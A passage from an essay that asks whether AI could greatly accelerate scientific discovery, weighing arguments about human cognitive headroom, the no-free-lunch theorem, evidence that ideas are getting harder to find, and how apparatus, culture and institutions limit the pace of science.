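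When another critic used the same example, McCauley answered that reciting differs from explaining, and that a child can memorise the Trinity as easily as the multiplication table without understanding either. He adds that his claim is about popular religion, and that he has always said theology is as unnatural as science. He also points out that two of his critics, Andrew Aghapour and Francisca Cho, discuss none of the dozens of experiments he cites. Smith thinks that replacing "natural" with "maturationally natural" avoids the important objections instead of answering them.

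McCauley has the better argument on this particular example, but whether religion comes easily has little bearing on how fast anyone could do science. Another of Smith's objections is more relevant. McCauley and Wolpert separate science, the wish to understand nature for its own sake, from technology, which has practical aims. Smith replies that chemistry, botany and anatomy grew out of practical work such as healing and farming, and that science and technology have never been separate. If a large part of discovery is practical problem-solving, then people have been under pressure to do it well for as long as they have made tools and medicines.

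In Smith's account, people do pure science with abilities that evolved for practical purposes, much as they play chess or the flute. She therefore agrees that selection did not reward pure science directly, but disagrees about how different pure science is from what selection did reward. Her comparison also shows that people can be good at things they did not evolve to do, since some play the flute superbly even though playing it did not help their ancestors survive. But no other species plays the flute, so nobody knows how well a creature adapted to it would play.

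### The case for large headroom

The optimistic forecast for AI starts from the idea that if natural selection did not favour skill at scientific discovery, humans are probably far from the best possible at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, makes this argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that natural selection did not specialise humans for building AI, so a machine with a larger, faster brain specialised for programming might achieve more than the whole of human civilisation.

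Evolution also faces restrictions that engineers don't, because it works in small steps and each step has to be useful. This is why no animal has wheels or steel bones. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* extends the point to minds, arguing that the trade-offs that constrain human thinking need not constrain artificial intelligence. Unlike a brain, a data centre doesn't have to grow from a single cell or run on food.

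Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started with none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations, and it surpassed the best human players in three days. This shows that the combined effort of many human minds can fall far short of what is possible, even in a game they care about. But Go is an unusually convenient subject, because its rules are completely known, a game takes few resources to play, and the winner is always clear at the end.

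### The case that AI will be specialised too

The AI researcher François Chollet started from a similar view of human minds but reached the opposite forecast. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. He asked readers to imagine a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. It would be adapted to grasping hands and eyes in a turning head, and might not survive more than a few days. On this argument, an AI system will depend just as much on the problems and surroundings its makers shaped it for. Chollet also argued that surroundings limit intelligence more than brains do. He has since put the point about specialisation more mildly, allowing in AI Podcast's *What is Intelligence* that every intelligent system has some degree of generality.

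Yudkowsky replies that the octopus example tests only the part of the brain that controls the body. He would expect people operating an octopus-shaped robot from a console to learn to control it by deliberate practice, as people have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. Humans have also walked on the moon, where none of their ancestors lived. So whatever humans are specialised in is broad enough to include much that evolution never prepared them for.

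Chollet gives another reason to doubt that AI has much headroom in a later post, which Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and mostly disagrees with. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. Raising the ratio is like making a ball rounder, in that little is left to improve once the ball is nearly round. This would matter a great deal if humans were close to the bound, but a bound can exist without humans being near it. Even a mind that drew every possible lesson from its evidence would also benefit from more evidence.

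### The no-free-lunch argument

Chollet's essay also drew on the *no-free-lunch theorem*, a mathematical result about problem-solving methods. In his words, no such method "can outperform random chance across all possible problems". If that is so, he argued, there is no such thing as general intelligence.

A small case shows why the theorem is true. Someone tosses a coin three times, and you have to predict the third result from the first two. For every opening pair, such as two heads, one of the eight possible sequences continues with heads and one with tails. So any rule is right for exactly four of the eight, and can do better on some sequences only by doing worse on others.

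However, the average counts all eight sequences as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that a world normally has no patterns. A forester who considered every possible record of seedling survival and death equally likely would see a thousand seedlings of one variety die and still give the next one an even chance of surviving. Almost any method would predict better than this in the actual world, even though the theorem shows that no method does better on average over all imaginable worlds.

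MIRI's reply develops the point with a rule of prediction that goes back to the eighteenth century, Laplace's *rule of succession*. The rule is for a coin that may be biased by an unknown amount. It starts by treating every possible frequency of heads, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next toss comes up heads is

P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

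Before any tosses, this rule gives 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 0.67. With 75 heads and 150 tails instead, it would give 76/227, or about 0.33. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, even if the bias isn't known in advance, so it does well in many different environments.

This generality has a drawback, which we can measure by comparing how much probability each rule gave a particular sequence in advance. If 225 tosses bring 150 heads, Laplace's rule gave the exact sequence about 27,000 times as much probability as the rule that always assigns 50-50 odds. If the coin is fair and the tosses bring 112 heads and 113 tails, Laplace's rule gave the sequence about a twelfth as much. So Laplace's rule loses in the environment that doesn't suit it, as the theorem requires, but the loss is small compared with what it can gain elsewhere.

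More general rules also exist. If the 150 heads and 75 tails had come in a repeating pattern of two heads and then a tail, a person would see the pattern almost at once, but Laplace's rule would miss it because it uses only the counts.

| Way of predicting | Chance of heads next, if the order looks random | Chance of heads next, if the pattern is heads, heads, tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 50-50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
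| Always say 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A person looking for patterns | about 0.67 | nearly 1 |

Yudkowsky places *Solomonoff induction* above humans on the scale of generality. It is an idealised method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those that need shorter programs. No real computer could carry it out, but it shows that the scale extends beyond humans. In a world with patterns, some minds can be more general than others, even though none is best at everything.

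The dispute returned in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, called human generality an illusion. He said that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine" but that there are many we can't imagine, as Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the theorem constrains any finite system but still called brains "extremely general", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. In 2026, LeCun and colleagues used the theorem again to argue against defining artificial general intelligence as truly general, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*.

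The theorem refutes any claim to be good at literally everything. It doesn't count against the forecast that AI will surpass humans at science, because science deals with one world, and that world has patterns. LeCun's own premise gives the forecast some support, because if there are problems that humans can't imagine, a mind with a different specialisation might be able to imagine them. AI could be as specialised as Chollet believes and still surpass human scientists, if it specialised in discovery.

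Yudkowsky's reply does not establish how much experience such a mind would need. He agrees that any general learner needs some experience before it can deal with a particular problem, and objects only to the assumption that the amount must be large. For Go, the experience needed was three days of games, which a computer could play by itself. Each of the foresters' plantings takes four years. If a learner needed the results of only a dozen, and had to choose each planting based on the one before, it would have to wait 48 years, unless it could find what it needed in foresters' existing records.

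## The view that each new discovery costs more to find

The United States does many times more research than it did in the 1930s, but its economy grows no faster. Small working memories and misleading intuitions can't explain this, since human minds have barely changed in that time. Many economists explain it by saying that people search as well as they ever did, but the remaining ideas are harder to find.

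### Progress per researcher

Economists start from an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers doubles and growth stays the same, research productivity has, by definition, halved. Lazier researchers, harder problems and worse management would all produce the same numbers, so this calculation can't identify the cause.

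Bloom, Jones and colleagues applied the identity to the United States in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They measured growth in *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired.

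Counted this way, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed by a little less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years. The factor of 41 is rough, because the spending data also cover software, books, music and films, and because productivity can grow for reasons other than research. But even if it were five times too high, research productivity would still have fallen eightfold.

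The total could also be misleading. If the economy keeps adding products and each needs its own researchers, the number of researchers can rise while progress per researcher on any one product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products.

### Chips, crops and medicine

Computer chips are their best-known case. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. That is a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Over the same period, the chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold. If P was research productivity in 1971 and S was the number of researchers, then

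1971: 35% = P × S

2014: 35% = (P / 18) × 18S

An 18-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years is nearly 7 percent a year, since ln(18) / 43 ≈ 0.067. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. A narrow count, which includes only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, gives an eightfold fall, and a broad count gives a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel's research would give a 347-fold fall, but Intel accounted for just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

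| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
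| Years of life saved, breast cancer trials | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |

Cotton is the only exception among the cases Bloom and colleagues studied, and only on the broader count of research. Cancer shows that a field can become easier before it becomes harder. Years of life saved per clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. For breast cancer, about 16 years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published trial in the mid-1980s, and less than one in 2006. Drug discovery has partly recovered. The number of new drugs approved per researcher had fallen to one-eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, but was back up to one-fifth by 2014.

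Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded companies and found that research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of them. This evidence is weaker because they had to judge a company's ideas by measures such as sales, which can rise or fall for many other reasons.

### The idea production function

The identity only records that research productivity has fallen. The *idea production function* adds an assumption about how the fall depends on what people have already achieved. A standard form is

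growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The level of technology, such as transistors per chip |
| S | The number of researchers |
| α | A constant for how productive research is at the start |
| β | How quickly further progress gets harder as A rises |
| λ | How well extra researchers add up; below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work |

If β were zero and λ were 1, as many growth models assume, a fixed number of researchers could keep growth steady for ever. If β is above zero, steady growth needs a growing number of researchers, and the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of S.

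Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in technology. This gives 0.2 for chips (7/35) and 3.4 for the whole economy. Each improvement in chips makes the next only slightly harder, but research productivity has fallen quickly because chips have improved so fast. After chip density doubles again, keeping up the pace of improvement takes 15 percent more researchers (2^0.2 times as many), while keeping up the economy's growth rate after its productivity doubles takes more than ten times as many (2^3.4).

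The value of λ matters less. If λ were three-quarters, an 18-fold increase in chip researchers would count as a ninefold increase in useful effort, and productivity would still have fallen ninefold.

We can use the same formula to calculate the effect of suddenly adding researchers. Suppose their number jumps tenfold and then keeps growing at its old rate. Technology at first improves ten times as fast, but each advance makes the next one harder, and growth falls back to its old rate. The level of technology ends up 10^(1/β) times what it would otherwise have been. That factor is only about 2 with the economy's β, but 100,000 with the β for chips, if chips that good are physically possible.

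### Is steady growth the right yardstick?

In *Must-Read*, DeLong (2017) finds it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. He is responding to an early draft that reported a 25-fold rise in chip research. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many transistors as the first. DeLong is not surprised that this takes 25 times as many researchers. Measured as transistors added per researcher, research productivity has risen more than a millionfold.

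Bloom and colleagues concede part of this, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Measuring absolute gains instead of percentages reverses the result for chips, but not for the other cases. Crop yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, so counting bushels changes the corn result by a factor of two at most, while research on corn seed rose 23-fold. The medical results already count drugs and years of life rather than percentages. For the whole economy, growth of about 1.5 percent a year multiplies productivity by 3.3 over eighty years, so the 41-fold fall shrinks to about 12-fold. In most of these cases, each advance therefore takes more research than it used to on either measure, though the size of the increase varies widely.

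### The easy ideas go first

The simplest reason for β to be above zero is that people find the easy ideas first. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a model of this by the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. In the model, the quality of new ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, so most ideas are close to average and very good ones are extremely rare. As the best idea so far improves, people have to try more ideas to beat it.

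| Quality of the best idea so far | Ideas to try, on average, before finding a better one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 741 |
| 4 | about 32,000 |
| 5 | about 3.5 million |

Likewise, the foresters' first resistant tree only had to do better than trees that all died, but the next has to beat ten good varieties. Real ideas may not follow a bell curve. If excellent ideas were more common than the curve predicts, the number of tries needed would rise more slowly, but it would still rise.

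### Too many combinations to test

Discoveries also make further discoveries possible. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the new plant varieties that breeders produce by crossing existing ones. A successful combination can itself be combined with other ideas. Once people had the light bulb, for instance, they could put it into desk lamps and headlights.

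*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which a hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs are good, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks modest for several rounds, but by the sixth there are about 153 million new pairs to test. If each test costs a million dollars, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year.

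From then on, having more ideas to combine makes no difference, because people can't test all the combinations they already have. Weitzman concludes that the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones limits long-run growth, so research grows only as fast as the resources for testing.

A good searcher doesn't test every combination, though. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never entered his mind. Charles Jones's model takes this to the extreme by assuming that people can sort through all the combinations without effort and need to work only on developing the promising ones. The growing supply of combinations then offsets the growing difficulty of improving on the best idea so far, so technology can improve at a steady rate.

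It is uncertain whether AI could sort that well. The essay reports a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which any searcher, however intelligent, eventually has too many combinations to sort. Counting combinations of every size, 266 ideas can form about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. This number is weaker evidence than it seems, because Go also has a vast number of positions, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players after looking at only a tiny fraction of them. But an AI system looking for drugs could not practise as easily as a program that plays Go against itself.

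### The burden of knowledge

The other main reason discoveries take more effort to find is that newcomers have more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that people have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer, which leaves less of their career for research, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on collaborators for the rest.

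Benjamin Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked out the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. The project lagged until Federico Faggin, who did, took on that step.

Jones looked for the same pattern more widely by collecting the ages of 55,000 American inventors and tracing their patents. Each decade, the age at first patent rose by 0.6 years, team size by 17 percent and a measure of specialisation by 6 percent. If inventors study for longer and still master a smaller part of their field, there is probably more to learn before reaching the frontier, although slower teaching would produce the same pattern.

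Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and inventors of major technologies did their great work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. After allowing for changes in field and country, he estimates that 40 percent of the rise came from an aging population, which had more older people to make discoveries, and 60 percent from a real change in when people do their best work. His model puts the start of an active research career at about age 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000. People did not make up for the later start by becoming more productive later in life.

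Jones used the world wars to test whether training causes the delay. Future laureates who were between degrees when a war broke out finished their doctorates about two years later than others. They could not skip the training they had missed. This is good evidence that great scientists need their training, but not that the amount they need has grown.

### Mathematics after the Soviet collapse

Teams could also have grown for other reasons. Communication became cheaper, equipment became more expensive, and scientists began listing helpers as authors instead of only thanking them. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) looked for a case in which knowledge grew suddenly but these other factors did not suddenly change.

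Researchers used theoretical mathematics to test whether the burden of knowledge leads to bigger teams. Soviet mathematicians led the world in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, but their government restricted travel and foreign publication and kept much of their work secret. When the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had much more to learn, mainly in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong. If the burden of knowledge does lead to bigger teams, teams should have grown most in those subfields.

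| Average authors per paper, outside the Soviet Union | 1970–1989 | 1990–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Subfields where the Soviets were strong | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Subfields where they were weak | 1.26 | 1.55 |

Teams grew everywhere, but Agrawal and colleagues found that collaboration rose about 8 percent more in the Soviet-strong subfields, after adjusting for other differences. Mathematicians in those subfields also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised. The same pattern appeared in Japanese journals, although Japan had taken in few Soviet emigrants, which suggests that competition with emigrants for jobs did not cause the change.

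This is the best evidence that new knowledge causes people to specialise and team up, but it doesn't show that they then make discoveries more slowly. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the Soviets' published less and had fewer major successes in the same period. Soviet emigrants made up for the lost papers, but there was no sign that mathematics as a whole grew much. Having more to learn could be part of the reason. So could a fixed number of university posts, which would slow mathematics even if the new theorems were easy to learn.

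### Tools and theories that lighten the burden

New knowledge sometimes replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy had to learn a system of circles upon circles, which later astronomers could ignore. Instruments also reduce how much scientists must learn, since a biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. Jones's own model allows new ideas to lighten the burden as well as add to it.

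In Jones's data, the age at which physicists did their prize-winning work fell in the early twentieth century and was lowest in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics was replacing older theory. Young physicists could reach the frontier quickly because much of what their elders knew no longer helped. The age has risen since then, and no other field in the study shows such a dip. Jones infers that revolutions of this kind are rare. Most new theories also leave people with much of the old one to learn, as in physics, where students still begin with Newtonian mechanics.

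### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

A separate line of evidence comes from citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. As Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, explain, their measure treats a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. The score is

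CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. Suppose that within five years, ten papers cite a study of root fungus but none of its references, six cite the study and at least one of its references, and four cite only the references. The study's score is (10 − 6) / (10 + 6 + 4), or 0.2. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

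Now suppose a database has lost the study's reference list. B and R are then zero, the sixteen papers that cite the study all count towards F, and the score rises to 16/16, or 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued that such errors caused the reported decline. A bug in plotting software had hidden many perfect scores from the original charts. Holst and colleagues checked a sample of works with perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did have references. Such records became less common over time, so the average score fell as the databases improved. Without these records, the decline in papers disappeared and the decline in patents shrank.

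The dispute reached *Nature* on 12 August 2026, with a comment by Holst's team and a reply by Park's. Holst's team claimed only that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline, according to the comment's title as given by VUB (2026), the critics' university. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, his team reran the analysis with the critics' data and statistical model and still found a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel laureate's. His team also pointed out that a fifth of the works in the critics' data were not research but items such as obituaries and children's books, which have no references that could be missing from the data. Both sides could be partly right if the decline is real but the original curve exaggerated it.

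*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper, so this is not a neutral count. But some of the studies don't use citations, so missing references can't have skewed their results. One, for example, compares the wording of patents. The list also includes exceptions, such as AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014. Another study on the list found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed about the same. If so, breakthroughs are about as frequent as they were, but far more papers are published for each one.

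*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that citations can't identify breakthroughs at all. Even if that is right, the case that discoveries are getting harder to find still holds, because Bloom and colleagues measured transistors, harvests and deaths rather than citations. Their results would also stand if the whole decline in disruptiveness came from faulty records.

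### Which costs would remain for AI

The two explanations for why discoveries take increasing effort have different consequences for AI. If the easy ideas have already been found, AI is left with the same harder ones as humans. If the reason is that each new researcher needs years of study, the burden falls on humans, because developers can copy a trained AI model instead of teaching each copy. A single model can also be trained on several fields, so it may not need a collaborator to explain findings from a neighbouring field.

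Benjamin Jones gives a rough idea of how large the human part is. He estimates that output per researcher fell by about 70 percent over the twentieth century, and that later starts alone cut a researcher's lifetime potential by 30 percent. Later starts are the smaller part of the decline. Jones calls them nearly half of it, but the effects multiply, so if later starts leave 70 percent of the original output, something else must have cut that remainder to 43 percent of its size (0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.3). Some of this further decline must also come from the burden of knowledge, because narrow specialists miss connections and spend time coordinating with each other, but nobody has measured how much.

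The size of the human part matters because the burden grows with knowledge, so it is part of β. If it accounts for a third of the economy's β of 3.4, removing it would lower β to about 2.3. The same growth in research effort would then make the economy grow 50 percent faster for as long as the effort kept growing. If the burden accounts for only a tenth of β, removing it would make the economy grow about 11 percent faster.

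Some of the effort spent on testing could also be due to the searcher's own limits. If the foresters' library already held enough evidence to rule out the trees that died, they did not need to test those trees.

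## The view that apparatus, culture and institutions set the pace

Some people think that in most of science, researchers' surroundings hold discovery back more than their minds or the supply of ideas do. A forester who had read everything in the library, for example, would still need land, seedlings and four years. Such surroundings range from particle colliders to the habits of journal editors, and only some of them would slow down a non-human researcher.

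### Intelligence outside the brain

Chollet's 2017 essay, which MIRI's reply quotes at length, treats the brain as one part of a larger system. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago probably spoke a single language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Chollet concludes that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people, and that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". On this view, improving the brain alone would do little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does little if the machines beside it run no faster.

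A clever person also needs a suitable problem. In *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says that Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who came across a big problem at the right time. Many people today may be just as able but never get the same opportunity.

Chollet's historical evidence is that more researchers have not brought faster progress. According to *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He explains this with a simulation in which researchers take turns to pick the most valuable discoveries their resources allow, and the first collects more than three times as much value as the third. But this is the easy-ideas-first explanation again, and it would apply to researchers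 in any surroundings. So we can't tell from steady progress by a growing workforce whether the environment or the supply of ideas limits progress.

Yudkowsky replies that no observation shows that brains ten times as fast would make no difference. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments, and guesses that AI would progress about 50 times faster. If researchers kept their present brains and got computers a thousand times as fast, he would expect AI to progress at most 5 times faster. Nobody has tested either guess, and the numbers would surely differ in cell biology, where experiments don't run on computers. The guesses illustrate how two inputs can both hold a field back, one much more than the other.

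Chollet also mentions feral children, who grow up without human culture and never develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky answers that children have nearly always grown up among adults, so natural selection wouldn't have favored a brain that could develop normally without them. The example therefore doesn't show how much of intelligence is in the surroundings. And if Chollet is right that much of it is in books, developers already give AI systems access to it by training them on books.

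### Waiting for cells, metal and money

In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium in 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticizes the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism". He accepts that machines may become smarter than people, but expects "not much" to happen the next day. Kelly argues that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and even a brilliant mind can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations would help, but researchers would still have to check a simulated cell against a real one, whose processes take time.

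Kelly quotes a forecast of the kind he objects to, in which a superhuman AI works out how to design proteins in a few hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. Even in this story, where everything works the first time, the AI spends most of its time waiting for the proteins to arrive.

Materials and money cause delays too. A superconductor laboratory may have to wait four days for a shipment of niobium and, if the results are disappointing, until next month for the money to buy more. A cleverer physicist would order the metal earlier but couldn't make it arrive faster. Building more colliders doesn't avoid the problem, since their magnets and sensors depend on mines and factories that also have limited capacity.

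Some sceptics also point to what employers pay for. Companies that profit from research spend heavily on laboratory staff, trials and marketing, while many of the best programmers work in advertising. These sceptics argue that if science mainly lacked good thinking, drug companies would outbid advertisers for these people. But companies pay for what they can profit from, and they can seldom keep most of the value of a basic discovery.

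*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, or choose better ones. How far better choices could replace experiments is a large question, but running many at once needs no extra intelligence. If a team of foresters could choose and plant four candidates at once instead of one, it would average a success every five years rather than every twenty, though it would need four times as much land.

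*Think Twice* also says that radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within the six years of the Second World War. It guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before. This exaggerates the acceleration, because radar and jet aircraft both existed before the war. But human brains and the laws of physics were the same in 1943 as in 1933, so whatever acceleration there was came from money, recruitment, urgency and bringing able people together.

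Other examples in *Think Twice* count against the view that apparatus sets the pace. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device of about 30 gears that showed the positions of the planets. Nobody made anything as complex for another 1,400 years. The balloon seems to have come late because nobody thought of it. That explanation fits the gears less well, because somebody did think of them and the skill was then lost.

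### Many minds that copy one another

A skill can disappear if too few people learn it well. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, build a general theory of invention on this kind of observation. They compare a society to a brain and its members to neurons, and argue that inventions come from the whole network more than from exceptional individuals. Some inventions begin as accidents, as when the engineer Percy Spencer noticed that radar microwaves had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Others combine existing ideas, which would explain why people often make the same discovery independently. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus and travelled among islands. Many inventions are small improvements on earlier ones, such as the incandescent light bulb, which at least 22 people had invented before Edison and Swan.

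Henrich's model from 2004 shows why the size of the network could matter. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the last. Most people fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or a useful mistake. Let α be the average loss in copying, β the spread of the results and N the number of learners. If the results follow the distribution Henrich assumes, the skill of the best person changes in each generation, on average, by

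β × ln(N) − α

We can see how this works with invented numbers for foresters learning to graft trees.

| Learners (N) | Loss in copying (α) | Spread of results (β) | Change in best skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1 | −1.0 |
| 400 | 4 | 1 | +2.0 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1 | +4.3 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | +1.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | +2.0 |

A group of twenty foresters gradually forgets how to graft, while a group of 400 gets better at it. Better copying or more variety can also let the group of twenty improve. Each extra person helps less than the last, because every tenfold increase in population adds the same 2.3 points. Harder skills are also harder to copy, so α rises as skill improves, until each population reaches a skill level it can only just maintain.

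The evidence fits the theory fairly well. On islands in Oceania, larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. Larger cities produce more patents per person. Both patterns could have other causes (big cities attract inventive people, for example), but experiments also support the theory. In three sets of experiments, successive groups of participants became better at a complex task when they could learn from more people. In one of these, the first group were experts, and later groups lost skill faster and ended up less skilled when they had fewer people to copy.

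Muthukrishna goes further in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) and says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". A famous chess game suggests otherwise. Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes their loss to the slowness of human speech, which prevents a thousand brains from working as one large brain. Both Kasparov and his opponents had learned from generations of other players, as the collective-brain theory predicts, but his opponents lost despite being far more numerous. The theory also gives individual ability a role, because Muthukrishna and Henrich think culture is more likely to start accumulating among animals that are already good at learning alone.

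When people can all see the same success, they tend to copy it and variety falls, so more contact isn't always better. But Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still so loosely connected that more contact would help.

### Rules that discard evidence

Connecting people is not enough if they pass on mistakes as readily as truths. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) credit legal, political and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds". These institutions work partly by limiting which arguments count, and those limits can also slow discovery.

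Yudkowsky argues in *Faster Than Science* that academic science uses evidence very inefficiently. When scientists change their minds for a bad reason, such as what their colleagues think, they need additional evidence to change them back. Because scientists can't fully trust their own reasoning, they wait for a public test even when the existing evidence should have convinced them.

This can leave out a lot of evidence. Suppose a law of nature is one of the roughly 4 billion equations that 32 bits can specify, all equally likely at the start. If each bit of evidence doubles the odds on the right equation, raising its probability to 10 percent takes about 29 bits, and raising it from 10 to 90 percent takes only about 6 more. A scientist who proposes the right equation for good reasons therefore had most of the necessary evidence before the experiment, but under the rules of science only the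 experiment counts.

Yudkowsky's own example shows why the rules might still be worth keeping. He thinks the evidence already favours the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, but physicists still disagree about it. Someone who is sure of an untested idea may be ahead of everyone else or wrong, and other people often can't tell which.

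In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens defends what he calls the iron rule. Scientists may think however they like in private, but they must settle public disputes by observation and experiment, without appealing to beauty, philosophy or religion. Strevens agrees that excluding these is irrational, because a theory's elegance might be a sign that it is true. But because the rule leaves rivals only one way to win, they spend years on tedious measurements they would otherwise never have made. He thinks science arrived so late partly because the rule is too strange for a sensible thinker to invent.

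### When a star scientist dies

Science can be slow because of who has influence, even if its rules are good. Max Planck wrote that a new truth triumphs when its opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The increase consisted almost entirely of papers that other scientists later cited often.

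| Rank of the paper by citations | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

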